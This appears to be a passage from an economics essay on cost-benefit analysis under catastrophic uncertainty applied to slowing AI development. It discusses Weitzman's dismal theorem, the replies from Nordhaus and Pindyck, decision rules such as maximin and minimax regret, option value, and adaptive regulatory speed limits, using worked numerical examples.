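Because the benefit is proportional to the fall in risk, only the average fall matters. Someone who is certain that the slowdown would remove 1 point of risk should expect the same net benefit, 0.7 years, as someone who thinks that 0 and 2 points are equally likely. Someone could even be 79 percent sure that the slowdown would achieve nothing and still favour it, if they saw a 21 percent chance of a 2-point cut. The possibility that the slowdown might not work is therefore a good objection only if it brings the average fall below 0.42 points.

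This holds while the change in each person's risk is small. If a policy cut that risk by 20 percentage points, income would limit what people could pay for it, because nobody can pay 24 years' consumption.

Analysts who are unsure of the hazard rate should also average the final probabilities, not the hazards. If the monthly hazard is equally likely to be 0 or 2 percent, the average hazard is 1 percent, which would give a 45 percent risk over five years. But the five-year risk is either 0 or 70 percent, so the correct average is 35 percent.

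### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman found a case where the average over possible outcomes has no finite value. He asks how much people would give up today for a guaranteed extra unit of consumption in about two centuries. The answer depends heavily on the "tail" of the forecast, which is the probabilities of the most extreme outcomes. A tail is thin if these probabilities shrink at least exponentially as outcomes get worse, and fat if they shrink more slowly.

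His argument goes like this:

1. With a curvature of 2, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone who has a tenth of today's consumption, and 10,000 times as much to someone who has a hundredth.
2. Suppose that the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve and that we know how wide the curve is. Terrible outcomes are then so rare that the average value of an extra dollar is finite.
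3. In reality we have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations, which include few extreme events or none.
4. Allowing for errors in that estimate turns the bell curve into a similar curve with a fat tail (statisticians call it Student's t).
5. As outcomes get worse, the value of a dollar now rises faster than the probability falls. The average value of a guaranteed dollar is therefore infinite, and people should give up almost everything they have to secure it.

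Weitzman calls this the dismal theorem. More data doesn't solve the problem, because any finite number of observations leaves a fat tail.

Weitzman doesn't take the infinity literally. To remove it, he sets a floor under consumption, based on a number like the value of a statistical life but for civilisation as a whole. In his example, this number is 1,000 times one person's consumption, and a catastrophe that ends all life has a 0.5 percent chance of happening. With a curvature of 2 and no discounting, people would pay 83 percent of their consumption to avoid it. His formula would give 33 percent if the number were 100 and 98 percent if it were 10,000. He argues that the answer depends on a number nobody knows how to measure, and that this number can matter more than the discount rate economists debate.

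The published AI calculations give finite results because they use a fixed price for each death and include no outcome worse than everybody dying. The same difficulty arises in choosing how much value to place on avoiding extinction beyond the value of the individual lives. Weitzman lists "runaway computer systems" among about half a dozen disasters whose worst case might be comparable to that of climate change. He worries less about asteroids, because astronomers have good evidence on how often they strike; there is no such record for AI.

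### Nordhaus and Pindyck reply

William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known economic models of climate change, accepts that extreme outcomes can matter a great deal, but thinks the theorem needs very strong assumptions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he shows that it holds only if the tail is fat enough relative to the curvature of utility and an extra dollar becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero.

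Nordhaus tests the first condition on falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He measures the thickness of the tail by an exponent, where a lower number means a fatter tail. He estimates it at about 4.2 for falls of more than 15 percent and about 2.4 for falls of more than 70 percent. He says that curvature must exceed the exponent plus one for the theorem to hold, and concludes that it probably doesn't.

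That threshold looks too high by one. In his data, the exponent describes the tail of 1 ÷ consumption, so the average value of an extra dollar becomes infinite once curvature reaches the exponent itself. The worst slumps would then satisfy the theorem at a curvature of 2.4, well within the usual range. The data are thin, though, because the most extreme observations all come from Liberia. A slump in one country is also a poor guide to a disaster that hits every country at once.

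Nordhaus also points out that the theorem does not model policy. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, their probability would not affect how much we should spend on asteroid defence, however terrible they were.

He suggests a check that an analyst can run on any model, using building rules near an earthquake fault as his example. The analyst plans first for the earthquake that comes once in 100 years, then for the one that comes once in 1,000 years, and so on. If the safe distance from the fault levels off, the analysis can handle extreme events. If it keeps growing, say from 200 metres to 400 to 1,000, there is no best policy.

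Calculations about AI pass this check if they count only people alive today, because the number of deaths can't exceed the current population. If future generations count fully, the total can keep growing as the analyst assumes larger future populations.

Robert Pindyck, who helped devise the rule for choosing between catastrophes, argues in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2010) that an extra dollar may become extremely valuable to a starving person, but not infinitely valuable. He compares two forecasts of global warming, both with about a 10 percent chance of at least 4.5°C. The thin-tailed forecast gives a 0.7 percent chance of at least 10°C, and the fat-tailed one gives 4.1 percent. He then assumes that the value of an extra dollar stops rising beyond some level of warming.

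His formula, with a curvature of 2, gives these average values for an extra dollar, compared with 1 if there is no warming:

| Warming at which the value stops rising | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 15°C | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| 100°C | 13.0 | 63 |
| Never | 13.0 | Infinite |

With a low limit, the thin-tailed forecast justifies more spending than the fat-tailed one, because it puts more probability on bad but not extreme warming. Pindyck concludes that whether the tail is fat matters less than the whole range of outcomes and how bad each would be.

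Weitzman anticipated this reply. He grants that a limit easily removes the infinity, but argues that the answer then depends on the limit. The table supports both the reply and his answer to it. The fat-tailed column is finite in every row but the last, yet it grows eightfold between a limit of 5°C and one of 100°C. Few people would defend 100°C, so the difference actually in dispute is smaller than eightfold. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas about catastrophe than to the details of the theorem, and that seems the right way to read him.

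### Tiny probabilities and enormous values

Nordhaus gives an extreme example of what goes wrong without a limit. Suppose a killer asteroid might hit Earth and we could deflect it for $10 trillion. The utility function in Weitzman's basic model implies that we should pay even if the probability of impact started with almost a million zeros after the decimal point.

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning "fanaticism". It lets a large enough prize outweigh any certain benefit, however unlikely the prize is. It can arise even when the prize is finite. A donor with $1 million could save about 200 lives through the best global health charities. Suppose a researcher asks for the money instead, claiming a 1-in-a-trillion chance of securing a future with 10 quadrillion people. The expected benefit is 10,000 lives, so the donor should apparently fund the research.

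But if the true chance is 1 in 100 trillion, the grant saves only 100 lives in expectation, and the charities are better. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish these probabilities, or show that the grant wouldn't make the outcome slightly worse. A researcher who favored the grant could also reverse the result by assuming that more people will live in the future.

Limiting how much any outcome can count would solve this. If no future could count for more than a trillion lives, the grant would be worth one life in expectation. But people would have to be almost indifferent between futures above the limit, and whoever sets the limit would largely decide the answer.

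Another option is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. Weitzman objects that treating a small, uncertain probability as exactly zero is arbitrary. A threshold also lets people divide a large risk into pieces small enough to ignore. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, a regulator would ignore a company with a 1-in-2,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but a hundred such companies would together create a risk of almost 5 percent.

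A threshold also does more harm if it applies to the effect of a policy rather than to the danger itself. People buy smoke alarms to avoid risks of around 1 in 10,000, and this is not usually considered fanatical.

A donor could also demand stronger evidence as the claimed stakes rise. If the donor lowers the probability that a claim is true in proportion to the number of lives it says are at stake, researchers can't strengthen their case by imagining a larger future. Most people treat extravagant promises this way, but it is hard to say why scepticism should rise at exactly that rate.

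The problem is less serious for AI than critics sometimes suggest. Most published forecasts put the risk of an AI catastrophe between 1 and 20 percent, and the slowdown in the example needs to lower that risk by 0.42 percentage points. The problem becomes serious when somebody justifies a policy by multiplying a very small effect by the number of people in all future generations, as Bostrom's argument from a very long future does.

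### Choosing with a range but no average

Some people would accept that the slowdown removes between 0 and 2 points but refuse to name an average. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for people in this position.

Under maximin, people choose the option with the best worst case. The Center for Progressive Reform's *On Buying Insurance and Ignoring Cost-Benefit Analysis* similarly argues that climate policy should be based on the credible worst case, just as people insure a house that will probably not burn down.

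Whether maximin favours a slowdown depends on why the range is so wide. One possibility is that the slowdown would remove whatever danger there is, but nobody knows whether the danger is 0 or 2 points. Another is that the danger is definitely 2 points, but nobody knows whether the slowdown would remove any of it. The table shows the worst outcomes in years of consumption.

| What is uncertain | Worst case with a slowdown | Worst case without one | Maximin choice |
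|---|---|---|---|
| The size of the danger | −0.5 | −2.4 | Slow down |
| Whether slowing down helps | −2.9 | −2.4 | Don't slow down |

The net benefit ranges from −0.5 to 1.9 years in both rows, but the choices are opposite. The insurance analogy fits the first row, because insurance pays out if the house burns down. In the second row, the insurer may refuse to pay. Maximin also takes no account of probability, so the choice in the first row would be the same if the chance of any danger were one in a million. Homeowners don't behave like that, since they won't buy insurance that costs too much for the risk.

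Under minimax regret, people compare each option with what would have turned out best. If they slow down and it achieves nothing, they regret losing 0.5 years. If they don't slow down and doing so would have removed 2 points, they regret losing 2.4 − 0.5 = 1.9 years. Slowing down has the smaller maximum regret in both rows of the table.

That is an advantage over maximin, but minimax regret works much like an average. With two options and a net benefit that rises in proportion to the fall in risk, it favours slowing down exactly when the middle of the range of possible risk reductions is above the break-even point. This gives the same result as assuming that the two ends of the range are equally likely. If the highest estimate of the reduction were 0.8 points instead of 2, the middle would be 0.4 and the rule would no longer favour slowing down.

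Minimax regret also favours compromise. If people could shorten the slowdown, and the loss it causes and its effect on the risk shrank in proportion, doing 79 percent of it would give the smallest maximum regret, about 0.4 years. Gan uses minimax regret to choose a fixed split of a company's computing power before anyone knows how safety research works. Among the rules he tested, committing in advance has little downside unless safety work also speeds up capabilities.

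People also tend to prefer a known chance to an unknown one, which economists call ambiguity aversion. A simple version gives a weight w to the worst case and the rest to the best:

**Value = w × worst case + (1 − w) × best case**

If the effect of slowing down is uncertain, a person should slow down only if w is below 0.79. If the danger is uncertain instead, they should slow down whenever w is above 0.21. A very ambiguity-averse person would therefore reject the slowdown in the first case and insist on it in the second, because they want the option whose result they can predict, which isn't always the safer one.

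Ambiguity aversion describes reasonably well how people feel, but a government that followed it would reject many policies that do good on average. That argument is weaker for a catastrophe, because good results elsewhere can't make up for an extinction. Weitzman suggests that his theorem may remove the need for a separate allowance for ambiguity, since the fat tail already reflects how little people know.

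### When slowing down could raise the risk

So far, the example has assumed that a slowdown does no harm beyond its cost. But a slowdown could shift development to less careful companies or countries, as in Gan's model, where some policies that slow the leader raise global risk. The table adds this possibility.

| Change in risk from slowing down | Net benefit at the middle of the range | Largest regret if we slow down | Largest regret if we don't | Minimax regret choice |
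|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 0 to 2 points | +0.7 years | 0.5 | 1.9 | Slow down |
| Between a rise of 1 and a fall of 2 | +0.1 years | 1.7 | 1.9 | Slow down |
| Between a rise of 2 and a fall of 2 | −0.5 years | 2.9 | 1.9 | Don't slow down |

The choice changes once the slowdown could raise the risk by about 1.2 points. Someone who opposes a slowdown because it might backfire should therefore say by how much. A possible rise of 0.1 points would barely affect the result.

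A strict precautionary principle does worse here because it forbids both continuing to develop AI at full speed and slowing down, and the government has to do one or the other. The principle forbids any action that might cause a catastrophe until somebody has shown that the action is safe. Continuing at full speed might cause one. Slowing down might too, by letting a reckless rival develop advanced AI first, and nobody can rule that out.

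People usually avoid this by applying the principle only to the option they already distrust. A supporter of a pause asks AI companies to prove that their systems are safe, and an opponent asks for proof that China will not take the lead. Weitzman sees the same difficulty in his own theorem, which he calls a "generalized precautionary principle". He asks whether taking it too literally would freeze all progress, and how to compare the fat tail of climate change with the fat tails of remedies such as nuclear power and geoengineering. If both options had an infinite expected loss, the theorem couldn't rank them.

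A milder principle is only that a lack of certainty is no excuse for inaction. This is sound, but it adds nothing to the average-based test. The burden of proof can still be useful for the narrower purpose of getting evidence. A company knows far more about its own system than a regulator does, so making the company supply the evidence is often the cheapest way.

### Leaving room to change course

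People may not have to settle the question now if they will know more later. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that uncertainty can favour preserving a natural area even when development looks better on average, because a society can develop the area later but can't undo the development. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later applied the idea to business investment, where a firm may do better to delay a project that would be profitable today. The value of keeping a choice open is called option value.

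Suppose a new AI system has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous. If it is safe, launching it is worth 10 years of consumption to each person. If it is dangerous, launching it kills everyone, a loss equivalent to 120 years of consumption per person. Waiting a year would make each person lose half a year's consumption.

1. Launching now is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 120 = 3.5 years, so it passes a simple cost-benefit test.
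2. If a year of research would show for certain whether the system is dangerous, people would launch it only if it were safe. Waiting is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.5 = 9 years.
3. If the research would catch only a fifth of dangerous systems, waiting is worth 4.2 years, which is still better than launching now.
4. If it would catch none, waiting is worth 3 years, and people should launch at once.

To justify the wait, people have to identify at least 8 percent of dangerous systems through the research. That is a low threshold, provided that they act on what they learn.

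The argument also assumes that launching is irreversible and waiting isn't. For climate change, both choices are partly irreversible. Pindyck notes that greenhouse gases stay in the air for a very long time, which favours acting early, but that money sunk into cutting emissions can't be recovered, which favours waiting. With AI, most losses from waiting are temporary, though some people would die before new treatments arrive and a country may never regain a lead over a rival. Losing control of AI would be permanent, so option value probably favours waiting more strongly for AI than for the climate. *Dynamic Benefit-Cost Analysis for Uncertain Futures* (Dudley, Pérez and colleagues, 2019) discusses a wider class of problems that, like AI, may cause irreversible change and need a worldwide response.

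### Learning by waiting and learning by using

Economists disagree about how fast society should adopt AI partly because they make different assumptions about where evidence about its risks will come from. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assume that society learns about the risks as time passes, and they find that adoption should be gradual. This makes sense if people learn by waiting, because they can use the technology more widely as they become more confident in it.

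Joshua Gans assumes instead that people learn about harms by using the technology. His 2025 paper, *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, finds that this generally favours faster adoption. If problems appear only in use, people learn nothing about them while nobody uses the system.

Which assumption fits depends on the harm. Return to the system with a 5 percent chance of being dangerous, and suppose that people run it at 1 percent of full scale for a year, which reveals whether it is safe:

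| Plan | Value, in years of consumption |
|---|---|
| Launch now | 3.5 |
| Wait a year and learn nothing | 3.0 |
| Small trial, where harm is proportional to scale | 8.9 |
| Small trial, where any use could kill everyone | 3.0 |

Gans's argument is persuasive for harms such as fraud, bad medical advice or lost jobs, because a small trial does limited damage. It fails for a system that could escape human control from a single data centre, because even a small trial carries the full risk. A sensible policy might allow wide use of systems that can do only limited harm while holding back the few that could do much worse.

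### An adaptive speed limit

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, people learn in both ways whether an irreversible technology is good or bad. A company decides how fast to expand the technology. The company knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks, because it captures more of the gains or suffers less of the harm.

The regulator could tax the company, cap its scale or combine the two, but doesn't know what the company has learned or exactly what it wants. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy with the best guarantee, meaning the one that does best for society in the worst case across all these possibilities. They prove that an adaptive speed limit achieves it:

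1. The regulator works out how far it would expand the technology at each date if it controlled the company and had only its own information.
2. It sets that level as a cap. The company pays nothing below the cap and may not go above it.
3. The regulator raises the cap when new evidence justifies it.

The proof first considers the case where the company has no private information. No policy can then do better for society than direct control by the regulator, so no policy can guarantee a better result than direct control gives in this case. The harder step is showing that private information never makes the result worse. If a company that likes risk chooses to stay below the cap, it must have a good reason for caution, such as bad news or the expectation of learning more soon. Society, which likes risk less, benefits from that caution too.

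A tax can weaken the guarantee because it gives a company a reason to hold back even when the technology is good. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the speed limit is the only policy that both offers the best guarantee and is one the regulator would never want to abandon later. This matters for AI because companies have little reason to plan around a rule they don't expect to last. The results still hold if safety research can turn a bad technology into a good one over time, provided that doing so doesn't get easier at larger scales.

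The guarantee covers only the regulator's ignorance about the company. The regulator still needs a probability that the technology is bad and a value for each outcome, because it sets the cap by maximising expected value. If its probability is badly wrong, the cap will be wrong too. The guarantee also requires that the regulator can measure and enforce the cap, that the company is no more cautious than society, and that there is no rival country.

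The proof does give a reason to prefer caps that change with the evidence over a fixed pause or a tax on computing power. The best policy in Bostrom's testing model has a similar logic, although he found only small gains from tests as crude as the ones he assumed.

### Public debate instead of a single figure

Susan Rose-Ackerman, a scholar of law and political economy, would give these calculations a smaller role. In *Putting Cost-Benefit Analysis in Its Place* (2011), she argues that cost-benefit analysis is still valuable but poorly suited to problems such as climate change and nuclear accidents, where the harm may be catastrophic and irreversible. In *The Limits of Cost/Benefit Analysis When Disasters Loom* (2016), she adds that analysts can't, even in principle, reduce such choices to one recommendation that maximises net benefits. She thinks politicians should make the trade-offs between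 values, using public input and experts' estimates of costs and risks. She also doubts that cost-benefit analysis can settle the later question of how to divide the costs between taxpayers, producers and users.

The slowdown example illustrates her point. An average net benefit of 0.7 years does not show who gains. If the slowdown removes 1 point of risk, a 20-year-old with 60 years left gains about seven months of expected life, while an 80-year-old may lose the chance of a cure. The figure also depends on leaving out future generations and on treating everyone's death as no worse than the sum of individual deaths. These are value judgments, and an economist has no special authority to make them for everyone else.

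Defenders of cost-benefit analysis reply that a government that refuses to put a price on lives still implies one through its decisions. If it rejects the slowdown while believing that it would remove 1 point of risk for half a year's consumption, it has valued a life at less than 50 years' consumption, or about $2.8 million. Its transport department uses a figure several times higher, an inconsistency that nobody would notice without the calculation.

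This reply is strong when people roughly agree on the probabilities, as they do for road safety, but it is weaker for AI. A government that turns down the slowdown may value lives highly but think the slowdown would remove only 0.2 points of risk. In that case, its refusal shows only that it values a life at less than $14 million. Observers can't tell from the decision alone whether the government places a low value on lives or expects the slowdown to do little, so they can't infer a single dollar value of life from it.

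Debate also has problems. People's answers about how bad extinction would be vary a great deal depending on the question, and a public consultation could be just as sensitive to how the organisers describe the choice. Future people can't take part, and neither can most of the people in other countries who share the risk.

Rose-Ackerman and her critics disagree less than they seem to, since she wants politicians to see the estimates and few economists want to replace politicians. An analyst can give the public the break-even figure of 0.42 points instead of a verdict. Citizens can then argue about whether a slowdown would achieve that much, and about whether 120 years' consumption is the right value for a life. If they reject the slowdown, they should be able to say which of the two numbers they dispute.
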